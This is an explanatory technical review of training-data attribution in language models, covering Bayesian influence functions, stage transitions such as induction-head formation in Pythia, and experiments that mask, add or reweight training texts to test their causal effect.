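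After each update, a forward pass records the loss on every token of interest. This gives each token a list of losses, one for each draw, and the covariance of two tokens' lists is their BIF. The forward pass computes every token's loss anyway, so scoring single tokens takes no more compute than scoring whole texts. Gradient methods would need a separate gradient for each token.

A token whose loss varies a lot can have a large covariance with many other tokens. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of both tokens' losses gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, Kreer and colleagues found high correlations between "She" and its French translation "elle", and between "3" and "three". Lee and colleagues also used correlations for their language models because they were more stable over training.

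For each Pythia checkpoint, they ran four chains of 200 draws and recorded the loss on every token of 600 55-token sequences at each draw. This gives 33,000 tokens, more than a billion ordered token pairs, and 26.4 million recorded losses. The forward passes cover about as many tokens as 13 steps of Pythia's training, so measuring many checkpoints is feasible.

With 800 independent draws, the correlation between two unrelated tokens would typically be off by about 0.035. Successive draws resemble one another, so the real error is larger. Averaging over many pairs reduces the error less than it would if each pair had its own draws, because all pairs share the same ones. Lee and colleagues also kept the draws from the start of each chain, before it had settled. If many losses drift upwards together during this time, the drift adds to their correlations even when the tokens are otherwise unrelated.

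### Why influence should peak or change sign

In physics, a susceptibility measures how strongly a system responds to a small push. It can become very large at a phase transition, such as when a magnet loses its magnetism. The BIF is mathematically a susceptibility, where the push is the extra weight on $z$ and the response is the change in the loss on $q$. Lee and colleagues therefore expected influence to change sharply at a stage transition.

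They use singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many different sets of weights make the same predictions. With $n$ training examples, it gives a region of weights a cost of about

$$nL+\lambda\ln n,$$

where $L$ is the region's lowest loss per example and $\lambda$ measures the complexity of the solution there. The distribution concentrates in the region with the lowest cost. Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one, and a $\lambda$ that is 10 higher. The complex solution becomes cheaper when $0.01n$ exceeds $10\ln n$, at about 9,100 examples. Ignoring smaller terms, the odds go from 9:1 for the simple solution to 9:1 against it within about 500 further examples. A steady increase in data can therefore produce a sudden change.

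#### The two-phase decomposition

During such a change, the weights may be in an old phase $U$ or a new phase $V$. Let $\pi$ be the probability of $V$, and let $\mu_z^U$ be the average loss on $z$ in phase $U$, with similar symbols for the rest. The law of total covariance splits the covariance into an average within the phases and a part between them:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_z,\ell_q)=(1-\pi)\,C_U+\pi\,C_V+\pi(1-\pi)\,(\mu_z^U-\mu_z^V)(\mu_q^U-\mu_q^V).$$

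$C_U$ and $C_V$ are the covariances within each phase. The last term exists because the loss on $z$ gives information about which phase the weights are in, and so about the loss on $q$.

If both losses are 2 lower in the new phase, the last term is $4\pi(1-\pi)$. The table gives its value for several splits. The last column gives the correlation if, within each phase, the two losses have zero covariance and a variance of 0.5 each.

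| Old phase : new phase | Between-phase covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 : 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 99 : 1 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 90 : 10 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| 50 : 50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 10 : 90 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

The covariance peaks at an even split. The correlation peaks there too, but less sharply, because both losses also vary more during the transition. A transition may therefore look more gradual in the language-model results, which use correlations, than in the raw scores.

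Let $D$ be the product of the two differences in loss, and suppose it is positive. The total covariance peaks during the transition only if $D$ is larger than the gap between $C_U$ and $C_V$. For example, if $C_U=0$, $C_V=0.5$ and $D=4$, the covariance rises to about 1.27 and then falls to 0.5. With $D=0.3$, it rises steadily to 0.5.

Influence can change sign permanently if $C_U$ and $C_V$ have opposite signs, or temporarily if the between-phase term briefly outweighs the within-phase terms. Suppose the transition lowers the loss on $z$ by 2 and raises the loss on $q$ by 1, as it might if $z$ is a repeated "Dursleys" and $q$ is the first "Mrs Potter". If the covariance is 0.2 within each phase, then at an even split between the phases the between-phase term is $-0.5$ and the total is $0.2-0.5=-0.3$. In that case, $z$ would be helpful to $q$ before and after the transition but harmful during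 it.

The between-phase term is largest for tokens whose losses differ most between the phases. According to Lee and colleagues, peaks can therefore identify the examples that characterise a transition. But these examples can be found from a loss table alone, because their losses change most across the transition. The BIF is more useful for the within-phase terms, which can differ between tokens with identical loss trajectories.

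### Eight objects in a small network

Lee and colleagues first tested the predictions on a two-layer linear network with 50 hidden units, whose learning has an exact mathematical description. The training data are eight living things, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. They form a hierarchy that splits first into animals and plants, then, among the animals, into mammals and birds, and finally into single species. The network receives the identity of one of these living things and has to output its 15 features.

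Starting from very small weights, such a network learns each distinction in the data along an S-shaped curve. If $s$ is the strength of the distinction in the data, $g_0$ its tiny initial strength in the network and $\tau$ a time constant, its strength in the network is

$$g(t)=s\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{2st}{\tau}-\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{g_0}-1\right)\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid from the section on learning times. A distinction twice as strong reaches half of its final strength in about half the time. The broadest distinctions are the strongest, so the network learns to separate animals from plants first.

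While it was doing so, "dog" was helpful to "sparrow" and harmful to "pine". Once the network began to separate mammals from birds, "dog" became harmful to "sparrow". This makes sense because the network at first gives all animals similar outputs, so any animal helps it learn the features they share. Later, a training step on "dog" also pushes the output for "sparrow" towards features that only mammals have. The same happened one level down, where "dog" was most helpful to "cat" around step 3,000 and most harmful around step 6,000, when the network was learning to tell the two apart. Harm peaked when the network's internal representations of the objects split into separate branches.

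An exact calculation for the linear network, the damped classical influence function, and leave-one-out retraining also gave a similar pattern. For the retraining, the researchers trained the network without "dog" and compared its losses with the original network's at every step. The changes of sign are therefore not an artifact of the BIF. The next section covers a further experiment, in which the researchers removed "dog" only briefly and found that the effects depended on when they removed it.

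Lee and colleagues chose the sampler settings for their main figure by how well the BIF scores correlated with retraining, so the close match between the two is less impressive than it looks. But they had first narrowed the range of some settings using a different quantity with a known exact value, and the correlation changed smoothly with the settings, so the match probably wasn't luck. A stricter test would choose the settings using some pairs of objects and check the scores on the rest.

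### Structural tokens in Pythia

To study influence in language models, Lee and colleagues sorted tokens into classes using simple rules adapted from *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A token can belong to several classes or to none.

| Class | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Word part | A piece of a word other than its end | "embry" in "embry-ology" |
| Word end | The last piece of a word with several tokens | "ology" in "embry-ology" |
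| Formatting | Layout characters | A new line, or a row of dashes |
| Induction pattern | The token and the one before it have already occurred together in the text | "Dursley" in the second "Mrs Dursley" |
| Left delimiter | Opens a section of text | "(" |
| Right delimiter | Closes it | ")" |

They computed the correlations between all pairs of tokens at public checkpoints of the Pythia model with 14 million weights, then averaged them for each pair of classes. They left out pairs of identical tokens, which could be highly correlated simply because the output layer uses the same weights for both.

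Left and right delimiters helped each other very early in training but soon became harmful to each other. This is plausibly because the model first learns that brackets are common in certain texts, so learning from any bracket helps it predict the others. Once it tracks whether a bracket is open, raising the probability of "(" lowers the probability of ")". A finer analysis split the delimiters into four types and found that opening and closing brackets of the same type could help each other later in training if they were curly, square or angle brackets, but not if they were round.

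Influence among induction tokens strengthened from around step 128 until about step 30,000, then weakened. According to Lee and colleagues, earlier research on Pythia's circuits found that the induction circuit starts to form at the same time and is strongest at about step 30,000.

Step 128 is surprisingly early for induction heads to form. Pythia had trained on about 270 million tokens by then, whereas Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form only after about 2.5 billion. The early rise may instead reflect the learning of common pairs. The rule for induction tokens selects pairs that occur twice within 55 tokens, and many of these are common phrases such as "of the", which a model can predict from 2-gram statistics without copying. Belrose and colleagues found that Pythia models did best on artificial 2-gram text at some point between steps 64 and 256.

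The late peak doesn't fit the two-phase prediction well either. Influence should be strongest when the model is halfway between phases, but it peaks at step 30,000, long after the induction window. The peak may instead reflect how much the model relies on the circuit at that point, which would be a change in the within-phase covariance.

Lee and colleagues tried four combinations of sampler settings and report similar overall dynamics for all four. They plotted results for the combination that best predicted a token's class from its 30 most influential neighbours. By the end of training, these predictions were better than chance for every class. However, choosing the settings this way favours strong influence within classes, so the strength of that influence is not independent evidence.

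### A dense run with artificial repeats

For the new Pythia run that they saved every 100 steps, Lee and colleagues replaced the natural induction tokens with test sequences made of random tokens followed by an exact repeat of them. No two sequences share a token. The model can predict the second half well only by copying from the first, so neither common phrases nor tokens shared between sequences can explain an improvement.

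The sampler's gradients came from ordinary training text. The artificial sequences were used only to measure losses, so they did not affect how the weights moved.

During the transition, the correlation between repeated halves of different sequences rose suddenly, peaked and then levelled off. The correlations between first halves, and between first halves and repeated halves, stayed low. These results are much better evidence than the result for natural text because they separate copying from anything else the model might learn at the same time.

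The researchers also measured each attention head's induction score, which is how strongly the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. In the heads that became induction heads, this score began to rise just before the correlation did, so the influence signal did not give early warning of the transition in this run.

The correlation appears only once the induction heads partly work, because noise that damages them then raises the loss on all repeated tokens together. Before that, the model cannot copy, so it predicts the repeated half of a sequence no better than other random tokens. The evidence on timing is not entirely consistent, however. In a separate model with 3 million weights, influence between repeated tokens strengthened faster after about step 2,000, but clear induction heads formed only around step 7,000. Testing whether influence can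 predict a transition would require setting an influence threshold in advance and comparing the first crossing with the induction score and the loss on repeated tokens across several seeds.

### Other explanations for the peaks

Ordinary training produces one set of weights at a time rather than sampling from a Bayesian posterior, and Lee and colleagues describe the link between the two as the main gap in their theory. In singular learning theory, an increase in the number of examples $n$ causes the transition, whereas Lee and colleagues keep $\nu$ fixed and move the centre of the distribution from one checkpoint to the next. A short sampling chain tied to its checkpoint may also never reach the other phase.

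Large gradients could produce a peak without a second phase. Near a minimum, the covariance is close to the damped classical score, which is large when both gradients are large and point in similar directions. Tokens whose losses fall quickly together are likely to have such gradients. The exact calculation in the toy network also gives peaks, even though it follows a single path of weights rather than a distribution. So a peak at a transition is consistent with the two-phase theory but doesn't confirm it.

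Looking at the sampled losses would test the theory more directly. If the chains visit both phases near the transition, the loss on a repeated token should cluster around two values, one from before the transition and one from after it. A single broad cluster would favour the gradient explanation. It would also help to start some chains from a checkpoint just before the transition and others from one just after, and see whether any move from one phase to the other.

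#### Sampler settings

The sampler settings affect what the scores mean. For a photograph of a lemon, the BIF scored photographs of oranges as helpful, while EK-FAC, a widely used approximation of the classical influence function, scored them as harmful. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both could be right, because oranges help a model recognise fruit in general but make lemons harder to identify. The sampler settings may determine which effect dominates. The same conflict arises between "dog" and "sparrow", so the step at which an influence seems to change sign could also depend on the settings.

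Scores from different checkpoints need careful comparison even with fixed settings, because the same amount of noise may barely affect an early model but badly damage a later one. Unrelated pairs of tokens provide a useful baseline. In the dense run, the flat curves for the first halves of the artificial sequences serve as that baseline.

It is also uncertain how well the BIF predicts the results of retraining language models. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned the 14-million-weight Pythia model on 100 random halves of a Wikipedia dataset and compared the actual losses with each method's predictions. The average rank correlation was 0.11 for the BIF, 0.20 for plain gradient similarity and 0.22 for EK-FAC. The spread was about as large as the BIF's average, which was the BIF's best result after a wide search over settings. The BIF matched EK-FAC on a small image classifier, so Kreer and colleagues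 attribute its weaker result here to the difficulty of sampling in language models. Lee and colleagues used a Pythia model of the same size, so their scores may be better at showing broad changes between classes than at predicting the effect of particular texts.

#### Texts the model has not read

The BIF can score a text that the model will not be trained on until much later. At step 2,000, a Pythia model has been trained on less than 2% of its training data, and the rest cannot have helped cause a transition at that point.

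Lee and colleagues reply that the meaning of the score changes slightly. The BIF measures the effect of changing a text's weight, starting from 1 if the model has read the text and from 0 if it hasn't. In the second case, the score measures the effect of introducing the text. This answers the objection that the score is undefined, but it makes the BIF a measure of local sensitivity rather than of a text's contribution over an interval. To explain a transition that has already happened, one should score only texts the model read before or during it.

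### Larger models and related measures

No one seems to have published a repeat of the induction measurements in a larger model. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the BIF to follow fine-tuning in models with 1 to 7 billion weights, and studied whether the models decline to answer unanswerable questions. They replaced the answers in selected training examples with refusals, and according to the BIF, the new versions helped this behaviour more than the originals did throughout fine-tuning. This shows that the BIF can compare two versions of an example across checkpoints, but the researchers did not look for a stage transition.

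Luo and colleagues also give a reason for caution about influence scores in general. They used EK-FAC to find the examples that should most encourage or discourage refusals. When they deleted these examples or doubled their weight, the effects were weak and sometimes in the direction opposite to the one predicted.

Nishida and colleagues' study of distance to the final weights, which covers much larger models, also suggests that influence shifts during training. In the model with 1.4 billion weights, the hardest fifth of the texts rose from about 20% of the total normalised score early in training to 25% in the middle, while the easiest fifth fell from about 20% to 15%. But their score doesn't measure influence on a particular query, so it can't confirm that influence among induction tokens peaks at a transition.

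Baker and colleagues replace the loss on the query with a measure of one component of the network, such as an attention head. They estimate how this measure responds when the training data shift slightly towards a certain kind of text. Like the BIF, these responses, called susceptibilities, are computed from covariances between quantities measured on perturbed weights. In a transformer with 3 million weights, the pattern of susceptibilities separated induction heads from heads that handle common word sequences.

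*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) applied this to single tokens in a model of the same size. It gave each token in context 16 numbers, one for each attention head, so that tokens with similar numbers affect the same heads. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) grouped tokens by their susceptibilities in the 14-million-weight Pythia model and found 510 interpretable clusters. About half matched features that another method, the sparse autoencoder, finds in a model's internal activity. The clusters remained coherent when measured with models of up to 1.4 billion weights. This is encouraging for using covariances in larger models, although it concerns the structure of the clusters and not their timing.

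If the BIF shows that influence among a group of tokens rises sharply at a transition, the tokens' susceptibilities could show whether the same heads are involved, and so whether the group depends on one new mechanism or on several that appeared together.

### From tokens to training texts

High influence between tokens of the same class shows that the model's predictions of them depend on the same weights, but not which documents the model learned to make those predictions from. For example, the artificial sequences in the dense run influenced one another strongly although the model never trained on any of them.

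The BIF is also symmetric. The influence of "dog" on "sparrow" equals the influence of "sparrow" on "dog", because covariance doesn't depend on order. The score therefore doesn't show which of two examples the model learned from, and that information has to come from the training record.

To extend the analysis from tokens to documents, one could use the repeated halves as queries and score the texts that the model was trained on during the transition. Scoring all of them would be impractical, because a thousand steps of Pythia's training contain about 2.1 billion tokens, and 800 forward passes over them would take nearly twice as much computation as the whole training run. Scoring a random sample of a few thousand texts would be feasible and would show whether, for example, XML influences copying more than fiction does, but the sample would probably miss the most influential individual documents.

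Chen and colleagues used a different method, which scored training samples directly, and found no surge in influence at the transition. This finding may be compatible with the results of Lee and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Repetitive texts may push the weights towards induction heads at a steady rate, while the losses on repeated tokens become correlated only once those heads exist.

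## Testing whether a subset of data causes a transition

An influence score predicts what would happen if the training data were slightly different. Researchers check the prediction by changing the data and training again. Retraining takes a lot of compute, so the experiments in this section use small models or change only a short stretch of training.

### Designing the experiment

Researchers should fix the rule for choosing which examples to change before they see any results. The rule could be "the 10% of texts with the highest scores" or "every text in which at least half of the token pairs repeat an earlier pair". If a researcher tries cut-offs of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% and reports the one with the largest delay, part of that delay will be luck. With a fixed rule, researchers can also repeat the test on another run with different training sequences.

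The method of removal also matters. Deleting a text moves every later text forward, so the two runs soon train on different batches at the same step. Replacing it with a random text keeps the order but adds new material. Masking leaves the text in its batch and ignores its gradient, so every other text stays at its original step. However, each step then averages over fewer texts, about 922 if 10% of a 1,024-text batch is masked.

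In models trained with Adam, suddenly giving some tokens extra weight makes updates temporarily larger, whichever tokens are chosen. Adam divides each update by a running average of recent gradient size. If some tokens start to count four times as much, the gradients grow, but with a common setting ($\beta_2=0.999$) the average takes about 1,000 steps to catch up.

As described earlier, the changed run keeps the original starting weights and data order, and a control run makes the same kind of change to a random subset. If $T_S$ is the date of the transition when the chosen subset changes, and $T_R$ the date when the random subset changes, the effect of choosing that subset is

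$$T_S - T_R.$$

The control subset should match the high-scoring subset in more than size. Suppose the high-scoring texts are mostly XML. Removing them removes repetition, but also many long texts, rare strings and files from code repositories. A better control can be built by grouping all texts by source, length and average token frequency, then drawing as many unselected texts from each group as the high-scoring subset has in that group. The control should also match gradient size, because in Nautiyal's "QZXBT" experiment, ranking by gradient size alone did about as well as the targeted scores. But if the match is so close that the control texts also contain whatever drives the transition, the difference between the runs shrinks even though the data mattered.

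One pair of runs gives only one difference, so the experiment needs several seeds. If five seeds give delays of 250, 400, 100, 350 and 200 steps, the average is 260 steps with a standard error of about 53, which is clearly above zero. The average delay can be clearly above zero even if the timing of the transition varies by a thousand steps between seeds, because each difference compares two runs with the same seed.

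The experiment should measure both when the ability appears and how strong it becomes. The time of appearance can be the first checkpoint at which the ability passes a fixed level, such as half its final level in the original run. The strength is its level at a checkpoint well after the transition. If the ability appears late but becomes just as strong, the change delayed the transition. If it appears on time but stays weak, the change weakened the transition. If it never passes the fixed level, the change prevented the transition, at least in a run of that length.

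Data that help a model learn everything faster will also make a transition happen earlier. Comparing the runs at equal validation loss can distinguish this general speedup from an effect specific to the transition. Suppose induction appears at step 7,000 in the original run and at step 6,300 in the changed one. If the validation loss is 4.0 nats at both points, the model probably went through the same development 10% sooner. If the changed run still has a loss of 4.2 nats when induction appears, the change affected induction in particular.

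### What removal and addition can show

Removing texts may not prevent a transition even if they helped cause it, because other texts can take their place. A simple model shows how this works. Suppose induction heads form once the pushes from training add up to a threshold $A$, and each step adds an average push $r$. The heads then form at step

$$T=\frac{A}{r}.$$

If the removed texts supplied a share $f$ of the push, the transition moves from $T$ to $T/(1-f)$. Removing half of the push doubles the time to the transition, and removing a tenth of it adds about 11%, but neither prevents the transition. Removing a tenth of the texts at random hardly changes the time, because the average push of the remaining texts stays the same.

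Removing a subset may also increase the effect of the remaining texts on training. If the model has not yet learned to copy, its loss stays high on every later text where copying helps prediction, and those texts keep producing large gradients. If removing the subset doesn't affect the transition, the subset was therefore not necessary, but it may still have contributed in the original run.

Removal can also fail when it drops whole documents but the behaviour comes from small clusters of tokens within them. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Coalson and colleagues, who traced toxic language in a Pythia model with 160 million weights. Dropping the 10% of documents with the highest influence reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of all documents reduced it by 33%, but made perplexity 21% worse and lowered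 performance on a separate language test. The document scores did not separate toxic passages from common function words and isolated outlier tokens in harmless text. When the researchers instead penalised small clusters of tokens during training, about 2% of all tokens, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10.

Adding data has the opposite weakness. If extra copies of some texts make a transition happen earlier, those texts can push the model toward it, but they may not have done so in the original run. For example, newly generated texts could speed up the transition in a repeat run even though the model never read them in the original. To argue that a subset contributed to the original transition, one needs to show that the model read it before or during the transition and that removing it has an effect.

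### Blocking and adding texts for induction heads

Chen and colleagues tested both removing and adding data on the four smallest Pythia models. They trained new copies with Pythia's original settings, seeds and data order, and saved checkpoints often while the induction heads formed.

They chose the texts with a score that they call mechanistic data attribution. It resembles the classical influence function, but measures the effect on one attention head instead of on a query's loss. For a head with weights $\theta_h$, the score of a text $z$ is

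$$-\nabla_{\theta_h} f^\top H_h^{-1}\,\nabla_{\theta_h}\ell_z.$$

Here $f$ measures how strongly the head promotes the correct next token in random sequences that repeat, and $H_h$ is the curvature of the training loss with respect to the head's weights. A positive score means giving $z$ more weight in training should strengthen the head's copying.

Chen and colleagues scored every text in the chosen interval. They removed texts by masking their gradients and added texts by inserting extra copies at a single point in training.

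| Model | Steps scored | Texts scored | Texts masked | Copies added | Added at step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 1,000–1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 900 |
| 31M | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 | 120,000 | 800 |
| 70M | 0–999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 700 |
| 160M | 0–799 | 819,200 | 80,000 | 100,000 | 600 |

At 1,024 texts per step, 100,000 copies fill about 98 steps. In the smallest model, they were added at step 900, before the model would otherwise have trained on any of the scored texts. The addition therefore tests the effect of earlier exposure as well as repeated exposure.

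Masking high-scoring texts made the induction heads form later, and adding copies of these texts made them form earlier, but the runs eventually reached similar induction scores. This held in all four models, whereas masking or adding the same number of random texts had little effect. Chen and colleagues conclude from the masking that the high-scoring texts are necessary for the circuit to develop. Given the similar final scores, these texts seem necessary only for the heads to form as early as they did without masking.

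#### Controls and measurements

Repeated pairs of tokens could also explain the effect, so Chen and colleagues built a stricter control for the additions, with the same inserted 2-grams and 3-grams as the high-scoring texts. The control also accounted for source and entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The high-scoring texts still had the largest effect, so they evidently have some other property that helps induction heads form, perhaps the way the repeats are arranged.

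The description of this control does not mention gradient size. But texts chosen for one induction head also scored highly for other induction heads, and about ten times lower for most heads of other types. Adding or masking these texts also changed the other induction heads. If the texts simply had large gradients everywhere, their scores would probably differ less between types of head.

Besides the induction score, the researchers measured how much the model's raw score for the correct token fell when they switched the head off. The changes in data affected both measures in the same way.

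Measuring a single head could still be misleading. In the model with 160 million weights, some heads became weaker while others became stronger, and one head's induction score fell by 0.26. A researcher who watched only that head might have concluded that the intervention prevented induction, even though other heads had taken over. In the smallest model, the changes were at most about 0.1 and mostly went in the same direction.

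Chen and colleagues also measured the model's gain from context, much as Olsson and colleagues had. The gain fell when they masked the texts and rose when they added them. These results support the link between induction heads and the use of context, but repetitive texts could also teach a model to use context in other ways. The researchers acknowledge that something else may explain both changes.

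Their general tests suggest a specific effect rather than faster learning overall. In three Pythia models, the loss on Wikipedia text and performance on factual questions stayed close to those of the original runs after the additions. Different seeds also gave similar rankings of the texts. But they used Pythia's original seeds for the retraining, so it is unclear how much the delay or speed-up would vary in other runs.

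#### How far other texts can substitute

To test whether particular texts mattered, Chen and colleagues replaced the high-scoring texts from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with high-scoring texts from earlier or later intervals between steps 1,000 and 2,000. All of these replacements worked better than random ones. The heads therefore seem to depend on a kind of text that occurs throughout the corpus, rather than on the individual texts the model read during that interval.

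In the experiment that masked 95% of the samples, Chen and colleagues chose those samples at random, so the remaining 5% still contained the usual proportions of markup, code and prose. The batches shrank from 1,024 texts to about 51, but the average direction in which they moved the weights stayed much the same. The experiment rules out a small set of irreplaceable texts, but it does not show that induction heads would form without any repetitive text.

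Masking the high-scoring texts is a better test of that, but it left many useful texts in place, since the top 10% contributed at most about half of the total positive influence. In the smallest model, the masking started only at step 1,000, after the model had read about a million texts. A test of necessity would mask every text of the relevant kind from the start and continue long after the usual transition.

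#### Artificial texts

Chen and colleagues also tested texts that could not have contributed to the original transition. They took the 2,000 highest-scoring texts for the smallest model and had the language model DeepSeek-V3 describe their patterns. It produced about 900 distinct patterns, then wrote text-generating programs for them. The table compares induction scores at the end of the training interval.

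| Model | Artificial texts added | Score without them | Score with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| 31M | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| 70M | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| 160M | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 |

For the largest model, 10,000 texts are only about ten batches. The scores do not show whether the heads formed earlier or became permanently stronger. Since the runs with natural texts converged later, earlier formation is more likely.

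Patterns from the 160-million-weight model itself raised its score to only 0.521, less than patterns from the smallest model did. Chen and colleagues see this as evidence that the same patterns matter at different model sizes. That is plausible, but a difference of 0.037 could be due to chance if it comes from single runs.

In the smallest model, the researchers varied how many texts they added and when, and used random texts as a control. Artificial texts worked better than natural ones up to 50,000 texts, but natural texts worked better at 100,000. They suggest that the larger set of artificial texts was too repetitive. Natural texts worked better when spread over steps 900 to 1,400 than when inserted all at once.

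### The same change at different times

Lee and colleagues varied the timing of an intervention directly, first in the toy network that learns about eight living things. They removed "dog" for 100 epochs (passes through the data) and repeated this with starting points 200 epochs apart. For each run, they added up the changes in the loss on "cat" and "sparrow" during the removal.

Removing "dog" harmed the learning of "cat" most around epoch 3,000 and helped it most around epoch 6,000, the same times at which the influence scores were most helpful and most harmful. The critical time for "sparrow" came earlier, which fits the order in which the network learns the broad and narrow categories.

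This is good evidence that an example's effect depends on when the network trains on it. But Lee and colleagues measured the loss only while "dog" was missing, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network went on to learn "cat" sooner, later or less well. It therefore can't show that the removal moved or prevented a transition.

Lee and colleagues' experiment with a language model does address this. They trained a transformer with 3 million weights for 15,000 steps and multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four during one window of 500 steps. They identified these tokens with the matching rule from the previous section. All runs had the same starting weights and data order. The paper mentions five such runs but lists six windows. They tracked the highest induction score among the heads in one layer.

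| Window with extra weight | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| Steps 0–500 and 1,000–1,500 | Formed late, or not stably |
| Steps 2,000–2,500 | Similar timing, but the score stayed high for longer |
| Steps 3,000–3,500 | Formed sooner |
| Steps 4,000–4,500 and 5,000–5,500 | Formed sooner, with a sharp rise during the window |

Without extra weight, the heads formed at about step 7,000 and the score peaked at about step 9,000. Adding weight could make the transition earlier or later, with the heads forming as early as step 5,000. Adding it during some early windows may have prevented the transition within the 15,000 steps of training.

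One possible explanation for the early harm is that extra weight on induction tokens reduces the relative weight of all other tokens. If induction tokens make up 20% of the text, multiplying their loss by four raises their share of the total weight to 50%. This could slow the learning of something that induction depends on, such as marking each position with the previous token. Another possible explanation is that the rule also selects common pairs such as "of the", so early extra weight may strengthen the model's 2-gram predictions instead of its copying.

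Lee and colleagues compared these runs with an unchanged run, but they report no repeats with other seeds and no control in which random tokens received four times the usual weight. The consistent change from harm to benefit across the windows is harder to explain by chance than any one result. A random-token control is still needed to show whether the early harm is specific to induction tokens or whether any large change in weighting would disrupt a model this early in training.

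These results contradict the simple formula $T=A/r$, in which an extra push always brings the transition forward. They are compatible with the results of Chen and colleagues, who added copies shortly before the heads formed or while they were forming. In the smallest Pythia model, for example, they inserted the copies at step 900, and the induction score rose steeply between steps 1,200 and 2,000. Inserting the same copies at step 100 would test whether repetitive texts can also come too early in Pythia.

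### Reweighting texts by learning time

Wang and colleagues used learning times to choose training data for part of a training run. They trained a reference model with 290 million weights and recorded its losses on a billion candidate tokens. They fitted sigmoids to these losses to find the tokens' learning times, then scored each text by the share of its tokens whose learning times fell between steps 2,000 and 3,800.

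They sorted the texts into ten groups by score. From step 2,000, they continued training with more texts from the highest groups and fewer from the lowest. Validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mixture.

The training loss also fell faster, but it seemed to be approaching a higher level. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model would end up worse, because the two runs' training losses come from different mixtures, and the selected texts may contain more that no model can predict. Continuing both runs for longer and comparing them on the same validation texts would show whether the early gain lasts.

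In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues adjusted the mixture throughout a run. They fitted a power law to the loss trajectory of each candidate text and used it to predict how much further the loss would fall. They then trained a model from scratch on 5 billion tokens and, after the first 1,000 steps, sampled the texts with the largest predicted falls more often. By the end, the baseline needed about 1.12 times as many steps as this model to reach the same validation loss.

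Both experiments sped up learning in general. Neither tested a particular ability, so they do not show that the chosen texts moved or prevented a stage transition. One could test this by measuring whether tokens with learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800 improved sooner, and whether they improved more than other tokens at the same validation loss.

The comparisons also use only the original data distribution as a baseline. The selected texts may differ from the rest in subject, length or token frequency, and any of these differences could explain the gain. A control with the same mix of subjects and lengths, but randomly assigned learning-time scores, would show how much the learning times contribute. The results support using learning time to choose data, but they are weaker evidence that learning time explains why the data helped.

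### What the order of the data can show

Some causal effects can be measured without retraining if the corpus was shuffled before the original run, because shuffling randomly assigns each text to a training step. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci et al., 2024) uses this random order to estimate how training on a batch changed the model's loss on that batch at later checkpoints.

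For a batch that the model reads between steps 2,000 and 3,000, such an estimate can be written as

$$\big[\ell_{\text{read}}(3{,}000)-\ell_{\text{read}}(2{,}000)\big]-\big[\ell_{\text{unread}}(3{,}000)-\ell_{\text{unread}}(2{,}000)\big].$$

The unseen batches come from later in the run, so the model has not yet trained on them. Suppose their average loss falls from 3.20 to 3.11 nats, while the loss on the batch the model has trained on falls from 3.20 to 3.05. The general improvement is 0.09 nats, and training on the batch lowered its loss by a further 0.06. Repeating the calculation at later checkpoints shows how long this extra reduction lasts.

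Subtracting the improvement on texts the model has not trained on from the improvement on texts it has helps separate memorisation from general learning, but it cannot explain a stage transition. When a model learns induction, its loss on repeated tokens falls in both sets of texts. The subtraction removes this shared improvement, which an explanation of the transition has to account for.

Comparing many runs with different data orders would probably not show whether more repetitive text early on makes induction heads form earlier, because the amount varies too little between runs. A Pythia model trains on about a million texts in its first 1,000 steps. If 1% of them are relevant, that is about 10,000 texts, and random shuffling changes this number by only about 100, or 1%, from run to run. Even if those texts alone drove the transition, the formula $T=A/r$ predicts a shift of only about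 15 steps for a transition at step 1,500. A deliberate intervention can change the amount by much more.

Unlearning, which is meant to remove the effect of some data from a finished model, is another way to avoid full retraining. Matlin and colleagues recommend it only for screening candidates. Suppressed behaviour can return after training on unrelated facts, and unlearning can damage knowledge close to its target. It is also applied after the transition, so it cannot show when the ability would have developed without the data.

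### Past influence and future value

An influence score may not show which data a model should train on next. Matlin and colleagues argue that the data that helped most in the past need not be the most useful now. The model may have already learned what it can from those data, while other texts may become useful only after it has learned an earlier skill. The value of a change in data therefore depends on the current checkpoint, the rest of the mixture and how much training remains.

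Lee and colleagues' timing experiment strongly supports this argument, since the same extra weight delayed induction at one stage and sped it up at another. Chen and colleagues' replacement experiment suggests the argument has a limit, since high-scoring texts from hundreds of steps earlier still worked in a later part of the transition. Past influence may therefore be a reasonable guide over a short interval in which the model is learning the same thing, but a poor one across several stages.

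Matlin and colleagues also distinguish between removing an example, changing its weight slightly, and replacing the whole mixture. An estimate for one of these changes does not automatically apply to the others. For example, influence scores describe very small changes, whereas a typical experiment masks a tenth of the texts or multiplies a loss by four. Adding up the scores of individual texts may also give the wrong effect for a group, because removing some texts changes how much the others matter.

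Their paper reports no new experiments. Its practical proposal is to use attribution to find general properties of useful data, then test whether selecting for those properties works on new texts. They want to compare this approach with methods that use less compute, such as filtering by perplexity, and to count the compute spent on finding the properties.

The first experiment by Wang and colleagues might not pass this test. If the 11% gain applies to the 1,800 steps between steps 2,000 and 3,800, it saves about 180 steps. The reference model had to train for at least 3,800 steps. If the second run used a model of about the same size, the reference model would have to be used more than 20 times to save as much compute as its training took. Wang and colleagues do note that one set of fitted loss curves can be used for many later runs.

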